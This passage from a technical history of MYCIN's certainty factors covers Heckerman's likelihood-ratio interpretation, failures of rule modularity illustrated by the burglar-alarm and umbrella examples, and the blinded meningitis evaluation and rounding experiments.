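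The 1975 certainty factor depends on the prior probability, but a factor based on the likelihood ratio does not. Both are still used under the same name. *Evaluating scale effects of topographic variables in landslide susceptibility models* calculates certainty factors from the frequency of landslides on each type of terrain, with a formula equivalent to Heckerman's. If landslides affect 1.2% of a region and 2.4% of its steep slopes, steepness has a factor of 0.51 by that formula and 0.01 by the 1975 definition. *Channels' Confirmation and Predictions' Confirmation* treats the original factor's dependence on the prior as a defect, and examines whether a measure without it could replace that factor in expert systems.

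### Other formulas that meet the same requirements

Richard Duda, one of PROSPECTOR's designers, had already noticed a resemblance between MYCIN's factors and the likelihood ratios in his own program. In PROSPECTOR, the odds of a hypothesis were multiplied by the ratio for each finding. Duda converted the ratios to a scale from −1 to +1 with the formula (L − 1) / (L + 1). On this scale, two factors x and y combine into

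(x + y) / (1 + xy)

Combining two certainty factors of 0.5 gives 0.80 with this formula and 0.75 with MYCIN's. Duda regarded one formula as an approximation of the other. Heckerman replied that neither was better, since both meet the requirements and agree with Bayes' theorem if the ratios are converted consistently.

The mathematician Petr Hájek had reached part of this result in 1984 by studying only the algebra of the combining function, without using probability. If the extreme values +1 and −1 are left out, certainty factors form an ordered commutative group. This means that any two of them combine into a third, the order and grouping make no difference, zero has no effect, every factor has an opposite that cancels it, and combining two factors with the same third factor preserves which is larger. For any such system, there is a scale on which combining becomes ordinary addition, which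 explains why formulas that look different can be equivalent. Heckerman supplied the connection between the numbers and probability that Hájek's result lacked.

The requirements also allow formulas that behave quite differently. Heckerman described a family of them, starting with Duda's. In the third, two factors of 0.5 combine into only 0.60. In later members of the family, the result approaches the larger of the two factors, so extra evidence adds almost nothing. MYCIN's builders had complained that supporting evidence brought their program to near-certainty too quickly, and Heckerman suggested that they might have had one of these other scales in mind.

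An expert's number therefore has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a scale. Heckerman proposed asking experts to imagine that a hypothesis has a probability of one half, and then say how probable the evidence would make it. This question specifies the starting probability, which the questions from MYCIN's builders did not. An answer of 0.8 means a likelihood ratio of 4, which is 0.60 on Duda's scale and 0.75 on MYCIN's.

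A second paper, Heckerman's *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (1986, online 2013), gives a more general proof, modelled on Cox's argument for probability. It assumes that a prior belief and an update together determine the posterior belief, and that two successive updates can be combined into one. If these operations are continuous and logically equivalent statements are treated alike, there must be a scale on which combining updates means adding them. A further condition, which links updates to probability, is that when two findings are conditionally independent given the hypothesis and given its negation, knowing one must not change the update from the other. Only the likelihood ratio and quantities that rise or fall with it meet all these conditions. Heckerman did not claim to have shown that every measure of change must take this form. He set out the conditions so that critics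 could say which one they rejected.

Dan Qiu and Joachim Dudeck wrote on the same subject in *Certainty factor theory: Its probabilistic interpretations and problems*, published in February 1992. The dblp computer science bibliography lists it in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Volume 4, directly before an article by Heckerman and Shortliffe on the move from certainty factors to belief networks.

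The three-line derivation is simple algebra and holds if the ratios multiply. The claim that no other reading is reasonable is easier to contest because it rests partly on judgement. In the first paper, Heckerman acknowledged that a scale other than the logarithm of the odds was mathematically possible, but it would mean that all the evidence for a hypothesis was dependent in one uniform way, fixed by the choice of scale. He found this much less attractive than conditional independence, so he made independence an additional requirement. In *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems* (online 2013), Schocken asked which real problems suit certainty factors and presented a theorem that defines the class of such problems.

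### Three or more competing hypotheses

Simple Bayes requires findings to be independent given each hypothesis. The likelihood ratios in MYCIN's formula multiply only if the findings are also independent given the *negation* of each hypothesis. With two possibilities, such as infected and not infected, the negation of one is the other, so the two methods make the same assumption. With three or more, the negation of one is a mixture of the others.

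Suppose an infection has three equally likely causes, organisms A, B and C. Two laboratory findings are conditionally independent given each organism, and each occurs with the frequency shown in the second column. Both findings are present.

| Organism | Frequency of each finding | Likelihood ratio of each | Probability by multiplying ratios | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
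| B | 90% | 3 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| C | 10% | 1/7 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 1.16 | 1.00 |

Simple Bayes gives the correct probabilities in the last column. Multiplying the ratios separately for each organism gives probabilities that add up to more than 1, because it assumes the findings are independent among infections that the organism did not cause. Of the infections that A did not cause, half come from B and half from C, so each finding occurs in 50% of them. If the findings were independent, 25% of these infections would show both, but 41% do, because an infection with the first finding probably comes from B, which usually produces the second finding too.

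Neither finding alone changes the probability of A, because each is equally common with A and without it. MYCIN's formula combines the two certainty factors of zero into zero, which leaves the probability of A at 0.33. But together the findings are strong evidence for B, which lowers the probability of A to 0.23.

The same problem arises with other numbers. In 1981, Pednault, Zucker and Muresan examined PROSPECTOR's formula and concluded that with three or more exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, both kinds of independence could hold only if no evidence changed the probability of any hypothesis. The philosopher Clark Glymour found a counterexample in which one finding did change the probabilities. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, then showed that under the same assumptions, for any one hypothesis, at most one piece of evidence can change its probability.

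Johnson's proof writes out the two independence conditions for each of n hypotheses and adds up the results, which gives

(n − 2) × P(e₁) × P(e₂) = (n − 2) × P(e₁ and e₂)

With two hypotheses, both sides of the equation are zero, so nothing follows from it. With three or more, n − 2 can be cancelled, which shows that the two findings must be independent in the whole population. They are then independent in all three of the groups that van der Gaag considered, so for each hypothesis, at least one of the findings has no bearing on it. In one of Johnson's examples with four hypotheses, the first finding affects only the first two hypotheses and the second affects only the other two. Both findings are useful, but no hypothesis receives support from more than one of them, so a combining formula is not needed.

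To show why the second kind of independence fails, Johnson describes two instruments that measure the same quantity with unrelated errors. If the true value is known, one reading gives no information about the other's error. If it is known only that the true value is not 20, the readings still tend to agree, because both are close to the true value. Johnson concluded that methods based on independence given each hypothesis could be useful, but those requiring both kinds were too restrictive.

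PROSPECTOR's designers had stated their assumptions for a single hypothesis and its negation, where the assumptions can hold. They can also hold for MYCIN's yes-or-no questions, such as whether an organism was significant. They cannot hold for MYCIN's main question, which of many organisms was responsible, except in the nearly useless cases Johnson identified. The 1975 definition had the opposite problem, because it was plausible that certainty factors nearly equalled probabilities for an organism's identity, but this failed for yes-or-no questions.

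### Why the chaining rule has no exact reading

When the evidence in a rule was uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's certainty factor by that of the evidence, or by zero if the evidence was more likely false than true. Heckerman showed that this function has no probabilistic interpretation.

The prior probability of infection is an average of the probability with chills and the probability without them, weighted by how common chills are. If chills raise the probability of infection, their absence must therefore lower it, and anything that makes chills less likely must also make infection less likely. MYCIN's function leaves the certainty factor for infection unchanged when chills become less likely, which would be right only if chills had no bearing on infection.

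The correct calculation needs to know how common the finding is in patients with and without the disease. Suppose a relative's report changes the odds that a patient had chills by a likelihood ratio r, and tells nothing about infection except through the chills. The report's likelihood ratio for infection is

[r × P(e | h) + P(not e | h)] / [r × P(e | not h) + P(not e | not h)]

The table compares this with MYCIN's multiplication, using Heckerman's formula to convert all the ratios. It also includes a rare sign that occurs in 5% of infected patients and 0.5% of uninfected patients. The certainty factor is 0.75 for the chills rule and 0.90 for the rare sign rule.

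| Sign | Report's likelihood ratio for the sign | Correct factor for infection | MYCIN's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chills | 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Chills | 1/4 | −0.53 | 0 |
| Rare sign | 4 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Rare sign | 1/4 | −0.03 | 0 |

For chills, MYCIN's answer is close when the report supports the sign but useless when it does not. A separate rule for the absence of chills, with a factor of −0.75, would correct most of the error, because the program would then reach −0.56. For the rare sign, MYCIN can safely ignore a negative report, because the sign's absence means very little, but it gives too much weight to a report that supports the sign. A report with a ratio of 4 raises the probability of the sign only from about 1% to 4%, so the patient probably does not have it and the report should hardly affect the diagnosis. MYCIN's function does not account for how rare the sign is, and treats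 the report as substantial evidence of infection.

PROSPECTOR's rules contained more of the necessary information. Each had one likelihood ratio for the presence of the evidence and another for its absence, which for chills would be 4 and 1/4. These two numbers are enough to calculate how often the sign occurs in each group. But PROSPECTOR also required prior probabilities from experts, which led to the contradictions described earlier. Heckerman's version of the chaining formula uses only the ratios, so experts do not have to supply a prior for each intermediate step.

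In 1986, Heckerman saw no reason to keep MYCIN's chaining function, and also advised against the minimum and maximum because they violate conditional independence. But in the later survey, Heckerman calls all three functions close approximations to the axioms of probability. In the table, the approximation is close for a common sign and a favourable report, but MYCIN's factor is more than five times too large for the rare sign.

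## Why uncertain rules cannot be treated as separate units

Better combining formulas would have removed some of MYCIN's errors, but others came from treating each rule as a separate unit with a fixed number. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Horvitz (1986, online 2013) quote an earlier description of the supposed advantage of rules. According to that description, a programmer could remove one rule after another and many systems would still behave reasonably, whereas removing a procedure from a conventional program would usually cripple it.

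Heckerman and Horvitz noticed that such descriptions conflated two kinds of modularity. Syntactic modularity means that a programmer can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, and the program will still run. If the other rules also remain true after the change, the system has semantic modularity. MYCIN's format guaranteed syntactic modularity, and the "myth" in the paper's title is the belief that semantic modularity comes with it.

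### Detachment and locality

Heckerman credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with dividing modularity into two principles, detachment and locality. Detachment means that a rule applies no matter how the program established its premise, and locality means that it applies no matter what else the program knows. The rule that parallel lines do not intersect satisfies both. A person who knows that two lines are parallel can conclude that they do not intersect, whether they measured the angles or read the fact in a book, and nothing else they learn about the lines will overturn that conclusion.

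Rules that hold with certainty satisfy both principles, because in ordinary logic new information never undoes a proof. An uncertain rule usually satisfies neither. Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate the failure of locality with two urns. The first contains one white ball and two black ones, and the second contains two white and one black. A player receives one of the urns at random and draws two balls without replacement, and the second ball is black.

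| First ball | Probability of the first urn before the second draw | Probability after drawing black | Certainty factor of the second draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The last column uses Heckerman's likelihood-ratio definition. A black ball is moderate evidence for the first urn if it follows a white ball, but proof if it follows another black ball, because the second urn has only one black ball. The rule "if the ball is black, then it is the first urn" therefore has no single correct certainty factor. If the player put each ball back, 0.5 would be correct for every draw.

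Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) traces the problem to the exceptions that the numbers summarize. A rule such as "smoke suggests fire" has more exceptions than anyone could list, so its author summarizes them in a number. Two rules may share exceptions or have entirely different ones, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which. The form of two statements determines how they combine in logic, but it gives almost no information about how their unstated exceptions interact.

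Pearl's criticism applies to any method that calculates the certainty of a compound statement from the certainties of its parts. He includes PROSPECTOR, although its rules used probabilities. Replacing certainty factors with probabilities would therefore not have solved the problem if the program still applied each rule separately.

### The burglar alarm

Heckerman shows how both principles fail in a story adapted from one by Kim and Pearl. Mr Holmes's neighbour Dr Watson telephones to say that a burglar alarm is sounding at Holmes's house. Watson is a practical joker, so Holmes calls another neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, who sometimes drinks but is far more reliable. She reports the alarm too. Three rules describe what Holmes can infer:

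- if Watson calls, then the alarm has sounded (0.5)
- if Gibbons calls, then the alarm has sounded (0.9)
- if the alarm has sounded, then there has been a burglary (0.99)

Parallel combination of the two calls gives the alarm a certainty factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45, or 0.95. Serial combination then gives burglary a certainty factor of 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

So far, the rules do better than simple Bayes would if it treated the two calls as direct evidence of a burglary. The calls are not conditionally independent given a burglary, because even if Holmes knew that a burglar had been in the house, he would not know whether the alarm had worked, so Watson's call would still make a call from Gibbons more likely. The rules represent this dependence correctly by connecting both calls to the alarm.

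Holmes then remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, and he hears on the radio that there has been one. Two more rules cover this. The newscast supports an earthquake with a factor of 0.9998, and an earthquake supports the alarm with a factor of 0.96. Together they contribute another 0.96 to the alarm, which raises it from 0.95 to 0.998. The rule from alarm to burglary passes the increase on:

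0.998 × 0.99 ≈ 0.99

The news should reassure Holmes, because an earthquake would explain the alarm without a burglar. Instead, the rules raise the factor for burglary from 0.94 to 0.99, which on Heckerman's scale multiplies the odds of a burglary by about five. Even without a call from either neighbour, the rules would reach a factor of 0.95 for burglary from the newscast.

This is a failure of detachment. The alarm rule is sound when the evidence for the alarm comes from its effects, such as the telephone calls, but not when it comes from another possible cause of the alarm. The combining functions receive only a number for the alarm, so they treat both cases the same way.

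Pearl calls an inference from effect to cause diagnostic and one from cause to effect predictive. A program can safely pass support from one diagnostic rule to the next, as when the calls are evidence of the alarm and the alarm is evidence of the burglary, but it should not pass support from a predictive rule to a diagnostic one. In *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning* (1988), Pearl similarly separates rules without numbers into those that create an expectation, as fire does of smoke, and those that suggest an explanation.

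An obvious repair is to add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, and Heckerman considers one with a factor of −0.7. The table gives the resulting factors for burglary. The last column is for the case where the builder also removes the rule from earthquake to alarm, so that the news no longer supports a burglary indirectly.

| What Holmes knows | Original rules | New rule added | New rule added, old rule removed |
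|---|---|---|---|
| Both calls | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Both calls and the news | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| The news only | 0.95 | 0.83 | −0.70 |

With only the new rule added, the news still raises the factor for burglary from 0.94 to 0.96. If the old rule is also removed, the news lowers the factor to 0.80, which is the right direction. But the program then treats the news as strong evidence against a burglary even if nobody has reported an alarm. In that case the news should make no difference, since earthquakes neither cause nor prevent burglaries.

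No other negative factor would solve this, because the same number must be used with or without the calls. The new rule violates locality because it is valid only when there is an alarm to explain.

The same pattern occurs whenever one effect has several possible causes. A driver whose car will not start may suspect an empty tank or a dead battery. If the radio is also dead, a dead battery becomes more likely and an empty tank less likely, even though a dead radio normally gives no information about fuel. Such cases are common in medical diagnosis because most signs can come from more than one disease.

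### Several reports from one source

An example from Henrion concerns the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Radio, television and a newspaper each report that thousands of people have died. Someone who hears all three becomes much more confident that the reports are true. They then learn that all three reports relied on the same telephone interview, and their confidence falls.

If each report has a factor of 0.6, parallel combination gives

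1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.936

The formula for combining certainty factors gives 0.936 for three reports that each support a conclusion with a factor of 0.6, whether or not the reports are independent. This total would be reasonable for three separate investigations. If the reports merely repeat one interview, the second and third add almost nothing, and the total should stay near 0.6.

A builder who knew about the interview in advance could write rules in which the reports support the hypothesis that the interview took place, and the interview supports the claim about the deaths, as the neighbours' calls support the alarm and the alarm supports a burglary. With a factor of 0.6 on the second step, the combined factor for the deaths would be 0.56. But the listener in Henrion's example learns of the common source only after hearing the reports, when the rules are already fixed.

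The formula gives too much weight to findings that tend to occur together, but Heckerman notes that it also gives too little to findings that tend not to. In the urn game without replacement, drawing one black ball makes a second less likely. Two black balls prove that the player has the first urn, but combining two certainty factors of 0.5 gives only 0.75.

### The messages of 1976

The MYCIN group ran into this problem while arguing about Victor Yu's meningitis rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints their messages. On 27 February 1976, William Clancey objected that no one could give a fact a weight "that is independent of the entire context". Two weak rules might together justify a belief that an infection was fungal, while another pair with the same certainty factors might not. If six weak signs appeared together, the program would combine the six factors, but a physician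 might find the combination implausible and ask why the patient had received corticosteroids.

Clancey suspected that Yu's rules worked only because they succeeded together, and that they were fragments of an argument that belonged in a single rule. Yu replied that he had separated the conditions because he believed they were independent. Keeping them apart also let him cover "a number of subtle clinical situations" that he would otherwise have missed.

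Jan Aikins wondered whether an outside doctor could add a rule to Yu's system without hurting its performance. Yu thought the risk was greater with MYCIN's older rules for blood infections, which lacked his fixed reference points. If an outsider added a rule to those, he thought, the program would probably malfunction. He agreed that adding a rule was easy, but said it was hard to justify the rule and to find the fault when the program began to recommend the wrong treatment.

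Bruce Buchanan was uneasy about the combining method but had no doubt that the meningitis rules worked well. The disagreement was therefore partly about evidence. Yu could point to the program's advice on the cases he had tried, while Clancey worried about combinations that had not yet come up.

Within a few days, Clancey decided that the problem affected all rules, including those with large factors. On 3 March he circulated a memo with three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

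- if the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, then expect rain (0.1)
- if it is summer, then expect rain (−0.9)
- if there are many clouds, then expect rain (0.1)

Clancey thought that each factor was right when he considered the rule alone. He then compared the program's result for each combination with the factor he would have chosen himself:

| Rules that apply | Computed factor | Clancey's preferred factor |
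|---|---|---|
| Forecast and summer | −0.80 | 0.21 |
| Forecast, summer and clouds | −0.71 | 0.50 |
| Summer and clouds | −0.80 | None given, but he judged the result wrong |
| Forecast and clouds | 0.19 | None given, but he judged the result acceptable |

In winter, clouds and forecasts of a 20% chance of rain are common and mean little. In summer Clancey expected neither, so he gave both much more weight. Given summer, clouds and the forecast, he leaned toward rain, while the program's result was strongly against it.

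The computed values come from the 1975 method. Van Melle's revised formula gives −0.89 for forecast and summer and −0.88 for all three, slightly further from Clancey's values. Under that formula, the forecast would need a factor of 0.92 in summer to turn −0.9 into 0.21, but Clancey had given it only 0.1 by itself. The mistake was giving the forecast one factor for every season.

The memo also proposed a general test, under which a set of rules is modular only if the expert would give the same factor as the formula for every combination of rules that could apply together. Three rules have four such combinations, and ten rules have 1,013. Proving that rules are modular can therefore take as many judgements as writing a rule for each combination.

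Clancey offered a quicker check for rules with equal certainty factors. If two such rules support the same conclusion, combining either one with a third rule should give the same result. If the expert thinks the results should differ, the rules are not modular. The check can expose a dependence, but passing it does not prove that the rules are independent.

The example also led Clancey to soften his view of Yu's weakest rules. He now thought that a rule with a factor below 0.2 might be more likely than others to be independent. If its evidence had been important in combination with something else, the rule's author would probably have noticed and given it a larger factor.

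### Grouping dependent evidence

The designers' main remedy was to put dependent pieces of evidence in a single rule, as Shortliffe's thesis had required. For the umbrella rules, Clancey proposed one rule for a forecast of rain in summer and another for a forecast of rain with clouds, so that the expert could give each combination its own certainty factor.

But if the old forecast rule stayed in the program, it would apply in summer as well, and the forecast would count twice. Clancey concluded that rules on the same question should either be mutually exclusive or have conditions that do not interact. To make them exclusive, the author must state in each rule which of the other findings are absent. Three yes-or-no findings have eight possible combinations, and ten have 1,024. Some may be impossible or unimportant, but the author has to consider them to find out.

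Clancey had heard that Yu kept his rules separate to avoid this growth in their number. Yu denied it, and Clancey said the account came from Lawrence Fagan. He still accepted that having "far more rules" was a valid concern.

Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), applied the same remedy to a simpler alarm story with one telephone call and one radio announcement. These are their rules for burglary:

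| Telephone call | Earthquake announcement | Factor for burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | −0.01 |
| No | No | −0.05 |

The call is now strong evidence without the announcement and weak evidence with it, as it should be. Three more rules cover the earthquake, so two observations require seven rules. If the announcement were garbled and Holmes had to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues.

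The rules also no longer mention the alarm, so a reader can see that the announcement weakens the evidence for burglary but not why. Heckerman objects that such rules group facts that are only remotely connected, such as a neighbour's call and a newscast. MYCIN's designers had wanted each rule to make sense to a physician on its own, and a rule that lists every relevant observation is harder to judge.

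MYCIN's rules continued to overlap, partly by design. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the Stanford group's 1984 book, describes redundancy as the best way the group had found to handle uncertain data. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is. If one result is missing or wrong, the other can still lead the program to the right conclusion. A single rule requiring both would fail whenever either was missing.

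The chapter concedes that redundancy was "at odds with the independence assumptions" of the certainty factor model. When all the overlapping evidence was available, the program could count the same information several times, and the rule authors had to prevent this themselves. An editing program could help find rules that used the same concept, but only a physician could recognize that two different concepts had a common cause.

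Besides grouping evidence, the designers recommended checking new rules for overlap and arranging rules in a hierarchy, where general findings had small factors and specific ones added support. If overlapping rules remained, the rule's author was supposed to choose factors that allowed for both complete data and mostly missing data. One factor cannot be exact in both situations, and the chapter calls the whole solution "not entirely satisfactory".

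These precautions also changed how experts chose their numbers. The chapter describes one style in which the expert considers each rule alone, as the group had originally intended, and another in which the expert compares a new rule with existing ones that have similar evidence or conclusions. In the second style, if the new evidence is about as strong as the evidence in a rule with a factor of 0.8, the new rule also gets about 0.8. This makes the factors more consistent, but the expert can no longer write each rule independently.

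### The direction of the rules

The certainty factor model is also difficult for the expert because its rules must go from evidence to hypothesis. In medicine, the evidence is usually an effect, such as a symptom, and the hypothesis is its cause. The expert must therefore state how strongly chills suggest an infection, although it may be easier to say how often the infection causes chills.

Heckerman cites work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman indicating that people are usually most comfortable judging from cause to effect. Experts can also judge from effect to cause, as MYCIN's did when they supplied hundreds of such rules, but Heckerman is concerned that this encourages errors, which an expert may not notice.

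Henrion explains that how often a disease causes a symptom is a fairly stable property of the disease. The probability of the disease given the symptom also depends on how common that disease and others with the same symptom are. If the infection in the fever example were ten times rarer, it would still cause chills in 80% of cases, but only 4% of patients with chills would have the infection, instead of 31%.

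Heckerman's likelihood-ratio definition removes the dependence on how common the infection is, but the certainty factor still depends on other diseases. Suppose that 80% of infected patients have chills, and an influenza outbreak raises the frequency of chills among uninfected patients from 20% to 40%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2, and the certainty factor from 0.75 to 0.50. An expert would have to revise the rule even though the infection has not changed. If the knowledge were expressed from cause to effect, the 80% could stay as it was, and the expert would only have to update how common influenza was.

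An expert could not simply write some of MYCIN's rules in the more natural direction, from cause to effect. A rule from infection to chills would not let the program infer an infection from chills. Mixing the two kinds of rule could also reproduce the error in the alarm story, where a rule from earthquake to alarm and a rule from alarm to burglary together made an earthquake count as evidence of a burglary.

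## How much the errors mattered in tests and in use

Invented cases such as the burglar alarm show that MYCIN's formulas could go badly wrong, but not how often they did. Shortliffe and Buchanan ran the first test for their 1975 paper. They simulated several hundred patients, which let them calculate every probability exactly, and compared the certainty factors given by their definition with those the combining functions produced. Most pairs were fairly close. The largest differences came from findings that were strongly related to one another, and Shortliffe and Buchanan acknowledged that the same problem had made Bayes' theorem hard to use.

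Wise (1986, online 2013), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, fitted a straight line to their data. MYCIN's response to evidence was only about 51% of the correct size. The line explained 74% of the variance, so the approximate factors mostly rose and fell with the exact ones. Halving every factor leaves the order of the hypotheses unchanged, but it could affect a consultation by pushing some factors below the threshold of 0.2. For example, the program would ignore a factor that should have been 0.35 because it would come out at about 0.18.

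### MYCIN's advice compared with physicians' advice

The Stanford group also evaluated the program's treatment advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of their 1984 book, describes the first two studies, which each used 15 cases of blood infection. Five Stanford specialists judged the advice in the first study, and ten specialists, half of them from other centres, in the second. In both studies, a majority of the judges approved the advice in about 75% of cases. The designers had hoped for 90%, but they did not know what score a human specialist would have received. The judges also knew they were assessing a computer, and one objected that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

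Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems by mixing MYCIN's prescriptions with those of physicians. A doctor who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. Each patient's actual treatment served as a tenth prescription.

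Eight specialists from outside Stanford who had published on meningitis then judged the prescriptions. For each case, each chose their own treatment and rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
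|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best faculty member. The ten prescribers differed overall by more than chance would explain, but such a small lead is no evidence that MYCIN was better than the leading specialists. The table supports the claim that its advice was about as good as theirs. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

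In the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone. For one of these patients, who had meningococcal meningitis, the judges split evenly over how broadly to treat the infection. Four chose penicillin alone, while the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, found that any two judges gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59% of the time. The judges approved 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, so two people approving at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. With such variable judges and only ten cases, the study could not have detected a small fault in the program's reasoning. Letsinger also scored the judges' own treatments by the opinions of the other judges, and half of the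 judges did better than the best of the ten prescribers. The judges may have had an advantage, because they could have looked at the list of prescriptions before choosing a treatment.

### The Clancey and Cooper experiment

The judges rated drug choices, and a program can choose the right drug even when its certainty factors are wrong. William Clancey suspected that MYCIN's numbers had little effect on its decisions, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the reasons. MYCIN's chains of rules were short, and the evidence for a rule was often certain, so multiplying factors along a chain changed them little. A single rule often settled a question, so the program needed the formula for combining rules on only a few important questions.

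In 1976 Clancey told the group that the system was insensitive to changes in larger factors, and Victor Yu replied that this was certainly not true of the meningitis rules. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this on the ten meningitis cases from the blinded evaluation. MYCIN stored certainty factors on a scale of 1,000 steps. Clancey and Cooper rounded the factors on all the rules to much coarser scales and reran the cases without changing the combining functions. With five intervals, for example, the only positive factors left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

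The table gives their results. The two middle columns show how rounding changed 0.2 and 0.8, the most common factors in MYCIN's uncertain rules. The cases with a new therapy are among those with a changed organism list.

| Intervals from 0 to 1 | 0.2 becomes | 0.8 becomes | Same organisms and therapy | Organism list changed | Therapy also changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
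| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

On the coarsest scale, only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 remained, so a rule with a certainty factor of 0.2 had no effect and one with 0.8 made its conclusion certain. The list of likely organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but seven patients would still have received the same drugs. One drug often works against many organisms, so the program could add or drop an organism without changing the treatment.

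The results with the finer scales suggest that Yu's small factors mattered less than he thought, at least in these patients. With four intervals, his factors of 0.05 and 0.10 became zero, while 0.15 rose to 0.25, enough for a single rule to pass the threshold. In six of the ten cases the laboratory had seen no organism in the spinal fluid, so the program relied on the clinical signs for which Yu had written his weak rules. Even so, eight of the ten organism lists stayed the same.

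However, rounding is a mild error. It raises some factors and lowers others, never turns evidence for a hypothesis into evidence against it, and never ranks a weaker rule above a stronger one. The experiment did not test errors that repeatedly push a hypothesis in the same direction, as counting one finding several times does. It also compared the program only with itself, so it did not show whether the three new therapies were worse than the old ones.

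### Whether good advice was evidence for certainty factors

The MYCIN group had answered criticism of certainty factors by pointing to the program's performance. The rounding experiment weakens that defence, because changing 0.2 to 0.33 and 0.8 to 0.67 altered the treatment of only one patient in ten. MYCIN's good advice is therefore little evidence that the experts' numbers were right. *The Problem of Evaluation* similarly concludes that the details of the factors mattered less than the content and structure of the rules.

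Yu and colleagues explained the program's success without mentioning certainty factors. MYCIN's knowledge of meningitis was more detailed than most physicians', and it always took rare diseases into account. It reflected experienced clinicians' understanding of which findings mattered, and it was more up to date than any textbook. In one case, the best treatment was a combination of two drugs that only recent specialist journals had recommended. In another case, a week of headache before admission was a subtle clue to tuberculous meningitis, and five of the human prescribers chose either no drugs or drugs that would not have treated it. A program that handled uncertainty differently could have had all these advantages.

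Szolovits and Pauker had reached a compatible view in 1978 by comparing several diagnosis programs. They separated the structure of each program's knowledge from its method of calculating with uncertainty, and suggested that other combinations of the two could have worked equally well. Nobody in the Stanford studies ran MYCIN's rules with a probabilistic method on the same patients. The evaluation therefore shows that certainty factors were good enough for choosing antibiotics, but it gives no reason to prefer them to probability.

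### Measuring the formulas against probability

In the mid-1980s, Wise and Henrion proposed controlled experiments that could test the formulas separately from the medical knowledge. They first constructed a complete set of probabilities for a small group of rules, spreading the uncertainty as evenly as the rules allowed. When new evidence changed some of the probabilities, they adjusted the others by minimum cross-entropy updating, which accepts the new values and otherwise changes the distribution as little as possible. They then gave MYCIN's method the same information and converted its answers back into probabilities. An "error" in these studies is the distance between MYCIN's answer and the minimum cross-entropy answer, which depends on an assumption about whatever the rules leave unspecified.

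Wise and Henrion's first example used rules for diagnosing four kinds of nuclear reactor accident. They compared MYCIN's method with a simple probabilistic one that treated the propositions as independent. In one test, MYCIN's method had a larger mean squared error than the independence method on the intermediate conclusions (0.065 against 0.011), but a smaller one on the accidents themselves (0.044 against 0.122). The independence method gave a conclusion a probability of one half whenever the rule's condition was false, which may explain why it did badly on the accidents, each of which was less likely than that. Wise and Henrion ran only four tests on this one set of rules, and called them illustrative.

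Wise then examined the functions separately, beginning with the one for conditions joined by "and". In the table's examples, two conditions each have a prior probability of 0.5. The table compares MYCIN's factor for the pair with the minimum cross-entropy answer, first for conditions that seldom occur together (a joint prior of 0.11) and then for conditions that often do (0.39).

| Factors for the two conditions | MYCIN's factor for both | Correct if they seldom coincide | Correct if they often coincide |
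|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| −0.8 and −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.99 | −0.89 |

MYCIN's minimum reflects only one condition. When the evidence is mixed, it leaves out the favourable condition and is too negative. When both conditions are doubtful, it includes only one doubt and is not negative enough. These errors are large, but most could not have affected a diagnosis because MYCIN did not apply rules whose evidence had a negative factor. In the first row, where the rule would apply, the error is small.

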